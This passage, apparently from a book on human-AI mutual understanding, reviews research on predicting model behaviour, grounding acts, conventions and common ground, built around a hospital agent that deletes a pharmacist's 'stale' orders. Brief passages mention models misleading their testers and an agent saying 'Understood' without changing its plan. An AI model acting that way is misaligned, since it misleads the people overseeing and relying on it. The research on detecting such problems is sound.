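Their experiment doesn't show what people could have predicted without any explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this by asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers twice, first without its explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the same two-stage design. With explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

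Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but in their results from people the benefit was very small and could be due to chance. The explanations did make people much more confident, and the same false confidence appears in self-ratings.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how the new question differed from the original. When the new question only replaced a word, such as "all" with "some", people correctly predicted 82% of the answers before they saw an explanation. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they predicted only 36%, worse than a coin toss, and only 40% after seeing the explanation. The man on the ward is an example of the second kind, because the pharmacist may have seen how the agent treats patients who have gone home and now has to predict what it will do with one who hasn't.

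People did better when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. The hospital should therefore ask the agent for its rule. If the agent answers, "I delete every order that nobody has edited for 30 days," the pharmacist can predict what will happen to the blood thinner order, as long as the agent actually follows that rule.

A language model is an unreliable substitute for the person in these tests. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's, but everyone had strict instructions to decide what the explanation logically implied. In Hong and Roth's freer test, an AI judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised the accuracy of two AI judges by about 15 and 31 percentage points, compared with 2 points for people. A hospital that tested its agent's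 explanations on another AI would greatly overestimate how much they help its pharmacists.

### Knowing where the AI goes wrong

Often a person only needs to predict when an AI will be wrong, not exactly what it will do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game about a factory line to test whether people could learn an AI's error boundary.

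An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective. The player could accept its advice, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when:

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8

Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when to distrust Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about round 45. That is a lot of practice for a rule with two features, even with immediate feedback on every choice, and the pharmacist would get no feedback until Monday.

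Players did worse when Marvin's errors followed two such patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more features. Randomness in the errors hurt performance most. If Marvin was sometimes right inside the pattern but never wrong outside it, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% outside, the share who chose correctly stayed near 50%. The real figures may be worse, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones.

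In one of their earlier experiments, an update made an AI more accurate but hurt the team, because the AI now made mistakes where people had learned to trust it. A good score on a prediction test is therefore no longer valid once the hospital changes the agent's model.

People have to guess from a few examples where a language model will succeed or fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

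A more capable model can produce worse results if its abilities don't follow the pattern a user expects. For example, imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus will probably trust it with all three. If she asks it equally many questions of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong. She gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right.

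Vafa and colleagues used the patterns in people's judgements to calculate how well real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones may fail on different questions. But a pharmacist who trusts an agent with medication orders because it tidied thousands of laboratory records without a mistake would still be generalizing from one task to another in the same way.

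In Marvin's factory, the game determined which objects were defective. The agent's deletion is a mistake by the pharmacist's standard but correct by the agent's own definition of "stale". If someone asked only how often the agent makes mistakes, the answer could be accurate and reassuring but describe only how reliably the agent applies the wrong definition.

### Checking every possible sequence of events

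All these tests use a sample of situations. For conventional automation, such as an autopilot, a computer can check every situation in a simplified description of the machine. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the machine and its operator's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program called a model checker runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence that leads to a mismatch between them.

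Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that makes the plane level off at the set altitude. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot started to level the plane off, so it disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and because the capture was no longer armed, the plane kept climbing. As it passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it might have met other aircraft.

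Rushby gave the autopilot two variables, its current mode and whether the capture was armed. He gave the pilot's mental model only one, whether the plane was going to stop at the chosen altitude. The two are consistent if the following holds after every event:

Pilot expects the plane to stop = capture is armed, or the plane is already levelling off

The model checker found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

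| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the plane stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plane gets close to the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing | No | No | Yes |

Researchers already knew about this problem, so finding it again shows only that the method works. The more impressive result came from testing a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after analysing the same autopilot by hand. Their repair kept the capture armed until the plane reached the chosen altitude. When Rushby added it to his description, the model checker found a mismatch that they had not reported. If the pilot told the plane to hold its current altitude, the repaired autopilot would lose the altitude he had chosen earlier. Rushby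 fixed that and found another mismatch, which occurred when the pilot pressed the capture button twice. After one more change, the model checker went through every reachable state and found no mismatches.

He also tested a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. If the cockpit had a light showing whether the capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, the pilot's expectations after each action were always correct.

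This method needs only the two descriptions, so it can find a mismatch before anyone flies the plane. A simulator study covers a small fraction of what could happen, and this crew ran into trouble only because the captain happened to touch the controls during the few seconds when it mattered. However, Rushby wrote a mental model that a pilot could plausibly have, without asking any pilots what they believed. He also says he has no idea whether his description of the autopilot matches the real one.

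A mental model can leave things out and still be good enough. The researchers Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who analysed another airliner's autopilot, set out in 2002 what an adequate user model has to avoid:

- It must not show the machine in one state when it is really in another. The captain's model failed in this way.
- It must not leave out a change that the user's own actions can trigger. The pharmacist's model fails here if her instruction can cause deletions and she thinks the agent can only archive.
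- It must not include a change that the machine can't make, such as an "undo" that doesn't work on deleted orders.

These conditions apply only to differences that affect the user's task, so the pharmacist's model can be adequate even if she doesn't know what a database table is.

Model checking doesn't carry over directly to an agent based on a language model. The autopilot Rushby described had four modes and a handful of rules. A language model can receive almost any text, its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can summarise as rules, and it may respond differently to the same instruction on different days.

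The hospital could still check the software around the agent. Rushby points out that a description may allow more behaviour than the real system can produce, because if nothing goes wrong in the looser version, nothing will go wrong in the real system. So the hospital could describe the agent as able to run any permitted command at any moment. The model checker would then find a sequence in which the agent deletes an order that the pharmacist believes she can restore. To pass the check, the hospital would have to block permanent deletion. The pharmacist could then recover the blood thinner order, but the agent could still take it off the ward's list.

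### Asking the AI about its partner

Reversing the test means asking the agent about the pharmacist and comparing its answers with hers. Bara and colleagues developed a version of this for *MindCraft* (2021), a study of pairs of people working together to make a particular material in a virtual world of blocks. During the game, the players reported what they had done, what they knew and intended, and what they believed about their partner. The researchers then trained computer models to predict a player's mental state from the partner's point of view. The models predicted whether the player had completed a step or knew how to make something, and what the player was making at that moment.

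The AI therefore observed two people and was not a partner in the task. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) builds on the same platform and adds the problem of working out a complete joint plan through conversation. In psychology, "theory of mind" means the ability to work out what others believe and want.

A hospital could ask its agent similar questions on Friday:

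| Question to the agent | Agent's guess about the pharmacist | Pharmacist's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know which cutoff you are using? | Yes, 30 days | No, she thinks it is 90 |
| What does she want to happen to stale orders? | Delete them | Archive them |
| What will she do on Monday if an order is missing? | Nothing, because she expects it to be gone | Restore it from the archive |

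The agent's score is the share of its guesses that match her answers, here 0 out of 3. Her answer counts as correct even when she has the facts wrong, as with the cutoff, because the question is about what she believes. She has to answer too, which makes the test harder to use at the weekend. But some of the agent's guesses can be useful without her answers. If the agent guesses that she probably doesn't know about its 30-day cutoff, it should tell her before it starts.

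An AI may also identify a misunderstanding and still misjudge how much it matters. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) gave models an exchange in which a person postponed something and a language model treated it as abandoned. Claude Sonnet identified this mistake in four of five sessions but never predicted that the person was furious. Models tended to predict mild unease. The most advanced models predicted the reaction better, and this exchange is only one example. In the hospital, an agent could realise that the pharmacist had meant "archive" and still mention the difference only in the last line of a long report.

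### Reading the AI's picture of its user

Researchers can also look for the agent's beliefs about its user without asking it. While a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates something from these numbers:

Estimated probability = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To build a probe for whether a user is an expert, researchers would collect conversations with users whose level of expertise they know, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the formula separates experts from beginners. They would then test it on new conversations.

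Hieu Minh Nguyen reviews this research in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). He describes a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues whose probes identified characteristics of the user almost perfectly at first, but with an average accuracy of 80% on real conversations. Accuracy improved as the conversations went on. Other studies found that probes could detect what characters in a scenario believed, including false beliefs.

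A probe might find information that the model never uses. Researchers test for this by shifting the model's activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether its behavior changes. According to Nguyen, such shifts significantly affected how well models answered questions about beliefs, so the information seems to influence their answers.

But detecting a user's general characteristics is very different from detecting what the pharmacist means by "stale". To train a probe for that, the hospital would need many conversations in which it already knew what each user meant, and it would have to suspect the misunderstanding beforehand. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give their customers.

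An AI's statements, activations and actions don't always agree. For example, GPT-4's answer about pork belly contradicted its explanation. An AI's predictions about its own performance can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models, before they attempted each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it. All of them were overconfident, although more capable Claude models tended to be less so.

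*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would solve mathematics and programming problems before it began to answer. The activations contained useful information about this, and the difficulty they encoded differed systematically from human difficulty. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can carry information about its likely failures that a direct question doesn't bring out, though they used different methods and so don't prove that activations are more reliable than the model's statements. They also suggest that the pharmacist shouldn't expect the agent to struggle with the same orders as she would.

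Nguyen also cites cases where language models misled the people testing them. If a model might do that, its answers about its partner are weak evidence on their own. When the answers, a probe and a trial run conflict, the hospital should go by the trial run.

### When a correct prediction is not enough

A person may predict every routine case correctly and still miss the one that matters. Suppose the pharmacist and the agent disagree about whether to take an order off the active list in only 3 of 3,000 cases. If a colleague picks 50 orders at random for a prediction test, the chance of including at least one of the three is only about 5%:

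1 − (1 − 50/3,000)³ ≈ 0.05

The other 95% of the time, she could get a perfect score. The colleague would have to test about 1,900 orders to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. It would be much more efficient to start with the orders where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those for dangerous drugs and patients who are still in the hospital.

She might also predict correctly that the agent will delete the blood thinner order, without wanting it to. The test should therefore ask her both what she expects and what she wants:

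| | The agent does what she wants | The agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **She predicts it correctly** | The work can go ahead | Open disagreement, which she can resolve before the agent acts |
| **She predicts it wrongly** | She may spend time on checks she doesn't need | Hidden misunderstanding |

A simulation score gives full credit for everything in the top row, including the disagreement. It also penalizes both kinds of wrong prediction equally, although only one endangers a patient.

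The agent might also predict correctly that the pharmacist expects to find the blood thinner order on Monday, but delete it anyway because its rule requires it. It would still get full marks for understanding its partner. The hospital could use such predictions by having the agent state, before each deletion, whether the pharmacist would expect it, and pausing the deletion if she wouldn't.

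## Reading understanding from conversation

Ratings, concept networks, decision questions and prediction tests require someone to answer extra questions, but researchers can search the record of a conversation for signs of understanding without interrupting the work. Some count the turns in which partners check or correct their understanding. Others examine whether partners settle on the same names for the same things, and still others keep a running list of what the partners have accepted.

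The pharmacist and the agent exchanged only one instruction and one "Understood", which leaves little to analyse. Their exchange would have scored as a success on all of these measures.

### Counting grounding acts

To count grounding acts, researchers define the types that interest them, label a sample of conversations by hand and usually have a language model label the rest. The table shows the main types from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), with invented hospital examples.

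| Act | What it suggests | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Understanding | The agent replies "Understood" |
| Follow-up | Understanding | The pharmacist asks how many orders the job will affect |
| Clarification | Uncertainty | The agent asks whether "stale" covers ward patients' orders |
| Over-response | Uncertainty | The agent adds a plan for next month that nobody asked for |
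| Repair | Misunderstanding | The pharmacist writes that she meant archive, not delete |
| Reformulation | Misunderstanding | She gives the same instruction again in other words |
| Restart | Misunderstanding | She opens a new session within 30 minutes and tries again |

Follow-ups and clarifications are easy to confuse because both are usually questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) describes testing a question by putting "OK" in front of it. "OK, how many orders is that?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "OK, do you mean ward patients too?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification.

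In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues analysed logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the conversations, and its labels had an average F1 of 0.75 when compared with human labels. The percentages below are shares of the user's or the assistant's turns.

| Act | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
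|---|---|---|
| User repairs or reformulates | 23% | 7% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant over-responds | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. People who played assistants clarified in only 2% of their turns, the same as the models. Users corrected or rephrased themselves more than three times as often with an AI as with a human assistant, which is a stronger sign of a problem. However, the tasks differed between the datasets, which makes direct comparison difficult.

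They also found that AI assistants produced too many acknowledgements, which gave users a false sense of being understood. The 2023 study had found the opposite: GPT-3.5 acknowledged far less often than people did. Different definitions may explain much of this disagreement. The 2023 study counted an acknowledgement only if the whole message did nothing else, while the 2025 scheme also counted an opening such as "I can help you write a story". A rate of grounding acts therefore means little unless we know how they were defined. The agent's "Understood" would count under both definitions.

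### Asking at the right moment

In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues measured timing as well as frequency, because an assistant that asked a clarifying question every 20 turns, whatever the user wrote, could match a person's rate without ever asking when it mattered. They took 300 conversations between people, in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave a language model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both messages.

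They measured how often the two used the same act at the same point with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a teacher and a model each ask five clarifying questions in 100 turns, but they ask in the same turn only once. They agree on that turn and on the 91 turns where neither asks, so their observed agreement is 92%. Two people who each asked at random in 5% of turns would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, which is poor, even though both asked equally often.

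For GPT-3.5, kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. Even between people, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 on the emotional-support conversations, so there is often more than one reasonable moment to ask.

Shaikh and colleagues then told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what the other person had said. The table gives the results for emotional support.

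| Act | Person | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with instructions | Kappa before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% | 0.12, 0.26 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 0.03, 0.05 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 0, −0.02 |

The model now asked far more follow-up questions than the person had, but often at different points, and the timing of its few clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance. If the hospital told its agent to ask more questions, it would, but it might ask about file names and still not ask about ward patients.

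Part of the cause seems to be the training stage in which models learn which of two answers is better. In one dataset used for this, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. When Shaikh and colleagues gave a small open model more of this training, its grounding acts agreed less and less with people's. GPT-3.5 is very old now, and newer models may be better at choosing when to ask, but the distinction between how often a model asks and when it asks applies to any model.

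### Do early problems predict later ones?

In the 2025 study, about 12% of the ChatGPT conversations and 8% of the Bing Chat conversations opened with a repair, reformulation or similar sign of trouble. When they did, the chance that the user's next turn also showed trouble was 30% for ChatGPT and 32% for Bing Chat. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that grounding failures compound. Conversations that started well also tended to continue well.

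An early repair is a useful warning even if early failures don't cause later ones. The pattern could instead arise because some requests are hard throughout and some users are more inclined to correct an assistant. Shaikh and colleagues also compare second turns after a bad start with first turns. Comparing them with second turns after a good start would be more informative.

A warning before the first failure would be better. A small model was trained to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it would miss many problems and raise many false alarms.

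They then collected 1,740 opening messages and tested whether assistants asked a question when the message called for one. The assistants correctly asked nothing for 96% of the messages that needed no question, but they asked a question for only about 2% of the messages that needed one. A small model that used the predictor's output to determine whether to ask reached 54% overall accuracy, compared with an average of 23% for unaided models. But the test contained only messages whose outcome a similar predictor had predicted correctly, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The newest assistant they tested was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is several generations old.

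### Settling on names

Partners who keep talking about the same things usually develop short names for them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied this in 1986 with a matching task, in which a Director described a set of abstract figures and a Matcher who couldn't see the Director's arrangement had to reproduce it. Each pair repeated the task with the same figures. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary of the study, the descriptions got shorter and the pairs needed fewer turns. People also began using definite phrases, so "a shape like somebody skating" might become "the skater".

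Researchers can measure this by counting words and turns in each round. They can also calculate a word novelty rate, which reflects how many words a description adds or replaces compared with the previous one, but not how many it drops. If the pharmacist shortened "the blood thinner order for the man on the ward" to "the blood thinner order", she would add nothing new. If the agent called it "the dormant anticoagulant prescription", almost every word would be new.

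*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) applied these measures to vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. The models played PhotoBook, a game in which two players each see three photographs and talk to find out which ones they share. Many of the photographs look alike, and they return in later rounds. Each of three models played 50 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers compared these games with recordings of people playing.

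| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 scored almost as well as people but wrote long descriptions, while people exchanged many short messages, each of which gave the partner a chance to object. The word novelty rate also fell fastest among people.

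Some of GPT-4.1's score did not come from understanding. Players marked each photograph "common" or "different", and in 56 of 150 rounds both players happened to have the same correct answers in the same order. A player who copied the partner's guesses in those rounds would get full marks. Out of a possible 6 points, GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 more in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 more. When Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the difference shrank to 0.26.

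They also tested whether descriptions that fitted the pictures better led to more success, using a program that scores how well a text matches an image. To check whether a description singled out the right photograph, they calculated:

Contrast = match with the intended photograph − average match with the others

How closely a description matched its photograph did not predict success in the game. People scored highest, but their descriptions matched the photographs least closely, because a partner who remembers the last round needs only a few words. A long, accurate description may therefore mean that two partners have not built up much common ground.

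The models in this study talked only to copies of themselves, so the results may be weak evidence of how they would work with a person. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of AI models settled on consistent names over repeated rounds, but human-AI pairs did not. The ability to form such conventions seems to depend on the pair rather than on either partner alone. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all four combinations of human and AI Directors and Matchers in 356 dialogues. The models could not produce and interpret descriptions well enough for smooth communication.

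Training can make models better at shortening names. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a method for training models on examples from human conversations. The models improved significantly but still fell short of people. But if a model has learned to shorten names because people do, a short name is weaker evidence that the model knows what its partner means.

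### What each speaker means by a name

Partners can also settle on the same name but mean different things by it, as the pharmacist and the agent did with "stale". To find such cases, researchers have to record separately what the speaker means and what the listener takes the speaker to mean.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) did this in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, using recordings from the MapTask corpus. The corpus has 128 conversations, all between two people. One describes a route on a map, and the other draws it on a slightly different map. Neither can see the other's map.

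For every mention of a landmark, GPT-5 recorded which landmark the speaker meant and, if the conversation gave enough evidence, which one the listener had in mind. Each mention then fell into one of three groups:

- **Aligned:** both people had the same landmark in mind (72.1%).
- **Pending:** the listener had not yet linked the words to a landmark, or the conversation did not show which one (26.0%).
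- **Misunderstood:** each had a different landmark in mind and believed that they agreed (1.8%).

How often a mention was misunderstood depended heavily on the maps. When a landmark appeared twice on the speaker's map but only once on the listener's, 12% of mentions led to a misunderstanding, compared with 0.2% when both maps showed the landmark in the same way.

In one conversation, the person giving directions had two vast meadows on their map and meant the lower one. The listener, whose map had only the upper one, asked, "a vast meadow?" The first person confirmed it, and each now had a different meadow in mind. Anyone counting grounding acts would have recorded a clarifying question and a confirmation, which look like careful communication. The two people had the same meadow in mind only after the listener described what was next to it, and the confusion came back later.

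The method also shows why researchers have to compare the landmarks people refer to, not just the names they use. In the original MapTask labels, two parked vans counted as one landmark because they had the same name, which hid misunderstandings. "Cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" counted as two landmarks, although both names belonged to the same place. When Li and colleagues stopped counting different names for the same landmark as misunderstandings, the overall misunderstanding rate fell from 7.1% to 1.8%.

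Even the 1.8% rate is uncertain, because a human check of 504 mentions found at least one labelling error in 5.6% of them, about three times the share of misunderstandings. Many of these errors may not affect whether a mention counts as misunderstood, but misunderstandings are so rare that even a few errors that do would change the rate noticeably.

GPT-5 also missed the most serious misunderstanding that Li and colleagues describe. One speaker mistook the end of the route for its start, and the two people misunderstood each other for almost half the conversation. Li and colleagues think GPT-5 failed partly because it had both maps, and so overestimated how much each person knew about the other's map. A supervisor who knows what both the pharmacist and the agent mean might make the same mistake.

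In a hospital, nobody starts out knowing what both the agent and the pharmacist mean by a "stale" order. A colleague can look up which orders the agent's query selects, but still has to show the pharmacist some of them and ask whether they are stale.

### Keeping a record of what partners have accepted

Common ground tracking follows a conversation as it happens and updates a list of what the group has agreed. VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built a system called TRACE that does this for groups of three people. The groups use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. TRACE takes in speech, pointing, the direction of each person's head, and the positions of the blocks. It then processes each utterance in four steps:

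1. It transcribes the words and replaces expressions such as "this one" with the block the person is pointing at.
2. It extracts the claim, for example "red = 10 grams".
3. It classifies the utterance as a statement, an acceptance, a doubt or none of these, using the words and the tone of voice.
4. It updates three lists, which contain open questions, claims with some evidence, and facts the group has agreed on.

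TRACE adds a claim to the evidence list when someone states it, moves it to the list of facts when someone accepts it, and moves it back when someone doubts it. If someone only says "yeah", TRACE treats that as accepting the most recent claim.

VanderHoeven and colleagues compared TRACE's lists with lists made by people, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × claims on both lists ÷ (claims on TRACE's list + claims on the human list)

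If TRACE lists six claims, people list four, and three appear on both lists, the score is 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6. A score of 1 means the lists are identical.

| List | Range across four groups |
|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.35 to 0.74 |
| Evidence | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Agreed facts | 0 to 0.21 |
| Evidence and facts combined | 0.23 to 0.46 |

TRACE scored zero on agreed facts for three of the four groups. It often identified what people were talking about but not whether they had accepted it, which is what matters for common ground. An earlier system did better on the same task, with scores for agreed facts ranging from 0 to 0.53, but it worked after the event and used hand-prepared descriptions of the speech and gestures.

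One mistake by TRACE shows how an error in one step can affect the next. Someone pointed at the red block and said, "okay, I guess this one's 10." TRACE identified the block and the weight correctly but classified the remark as an acceptance, perhaps because of the "okay". Since nobody had yet proposed that weight, there was nothing to accept, and the claim never became a fact.

Typed messages would avoid the problems with speech and pointing, but even a perfect tracker would miss the misunderstanding between the pharmacist and the agent. From what the two wrote, it would correctly record her instruction as a statement and "Understood" as an acceptance, then list "the agent will clear the stale orders" as agreed. TRACE also keeps one set of lists for the whole group, and VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest adding individual beliefs that the group doesn't share. A tracker for the hospital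 would need a separate entry for each partner, with "archive" in one and "delete" in the other, but this conversation doesn't contain the information to fill in either.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

In the puzzle benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues, a Helper tells a Worker how to build a pattern. The benchmark combines conversation measures with a record of what the partners did. Forty people worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In each role, half the pairs had a shared view (the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker reported a move). The other pairs had only text.

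After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different patterns, which gave them a reason to develop names for the pieces. GPT-5.2 labelled each message as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the partner had written. The researchers based their expectations on earlier studies of human pairs, especially a 2013 study by Gergle, Kraut and Fussell.

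| Measure | Expected from human pairs | Result with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct puzzles | More with a shared view | More with a shared view |
| Accuracy over four puzzles | Improves | No significant change |
| Amount of talk without a shared view | More | No significant difference |
| Clarifications and repairs without a shared view | More | Fewer |
| Names for the pieces | Partners increasingly share them | Few shared descriptions, but people adopted the AI's piece numbers |

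When human pairs can't see each other's work, they usually make up for it by checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 checked less and got more puzzles wrong. In one exchange, a person who had just placed a piece asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece instead of asking where the person had put the last one.

GPT-4.1 also accepted corrections without retaining them. One person told it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece in the wrong orientation again, and the person had to repeat the correction.

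GPT-4.1 kept writing long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when people would write "the checkerboard". But people started to use piece numbers such as "ID16", which GPT-4.1 had introduced because its software needed them to move the pieces. This convergence was one-sided, and people had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. But a number identifies exactly one piece, while a description may fit several that look alike. The pharmacist and the agent would also have been safer using order numbers than the word "stale", though they would still have disagreed about what "clear" meant.

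A drop in word count was no more reliable as a sign of understanding. Human Helpers who could see the Worker's progress wrote less as the puzzles went on, which fits the usual pattern of growing efficiency. But GPT-4.1 as Helper wrote less when it could not see the progress, apparently because it made less effort to check anything.

Poelitz and colleagues ran no human pairs themselves, and some of the earlier studies used speech, so part of the difference may come from typing. Each combination of role and view had only ten people. Poelitz and colleagues also stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The benchmark's more lasting lesson is that researchers need to know whether the puzzle was solved correctly before they can interpret the conversation.

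### Why few repairs can be a bad sign

A conversation with few repairs may mean that the partners understand each other or that they haven't noticed a misunderstanding. The number of repairs depends on three things:

Repairs = misunderstandings × share noticed × share of those that somebody corrects

If partners have 10 misunderstandings and notice and correct 80% of them, they make eight repairs and two go unnoticed. If they have 40 and notice and correct only 20%, they also make eight repairs, but 32 go unnoticed. In the puzzle study, removing the shared view probably caused more misunderstandings and reduced the share that anyone noticed, so repairs fell as errors rose.

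People may also stop correcting a partner even when they notice a problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed they were talking to an AI. In the puzzle study, people asked fewer clarifying questions over time, and Poelitz and colleagues suspect people gave up because GPT-4.1 did not build on the answers.

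A high number of repairs is easier to interpret than a low one, because each repair shows that somebody noticed a problem. Recording who made each repair also helps. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) propose judging a collaboration by who carries the burden of repair. They based this on 16 interviews with people who build or use such systems and did not test it as a measure, but the reasoning is sound. If the pharmacist has made every correction in the past month, the agent is probably not detecting misunderstandings, so nobody will catch the ones she misses at the weekend.

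More clarifying questions are not always a good sign either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who answer an AI's questions feel better understood and then check its work less carefully. If so, asking the pharmacist three questions about file formats could make her more confident without making her any safer.

The agent's "Understood" has all these problems. It is an acknowledgement, so it raises the count of grounding acts. It contains no sign of trouble, so the exchange has a repair rate of zero. Liu and colleagues point out that an annotator cannot detect this kind of hidden disagreement from a transcript. The agent can also say "Understood" without changing its plan, and unlike a restatement of the task, the word contains nothing that the pharmacist could check.

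The hospital can test whether a message changes the agent's plan. Suppose the pharmacist adds, "Only for patients who have gone home," and the agent again replies, "Understood." A colleague can use a copy of the database to list the orders the agent would have deleted before her message and the orders it would delete after it. If the blood thinner order is on both lists, the agent has acknowledged her correction without following it.

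## Restating the task before acting

If the agent had told the pharmacist what it thought the task was, instead of replying "Understood", she could have compared that with what she meant. Pilots, doctors and soldiers restate instructions for this reason, and some of their methods require much more understanding than others.

### Repeating the words

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to contact Kansas City Center on 125.46, the pilot answers "twenty-five forty-six" and gives the aircraft's call sign. This reply is called a readback. According to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, US controllers must check that a readback is correct, whereas the guidance for pilots says only that they "should" give one. The check fails if the pilot repeats the instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't notice.

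In studies of control towers from 1993 and 1996, the aviation researcher Kim Cardosi found errors in at most 1% of pilots' readbacks. Controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected, or at most about 40 in every 10,000 readbacks. The system is safe mostly because pilots seldom get the words wrong.

A readback also can't reveal that the instruction itself was wrong, because a pilot who correctly repeats a wrong frequency passes the check. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, summarise an earlier review of incident reports from the Kansas City centre. Controllers had given out the wrong frequency in 14% of the cases of lost radio contact, while pilot mistakes of all kinds accounted for 13%. Sending instructions as text gets rid of readback errors, but Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send a clearance by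 accident.

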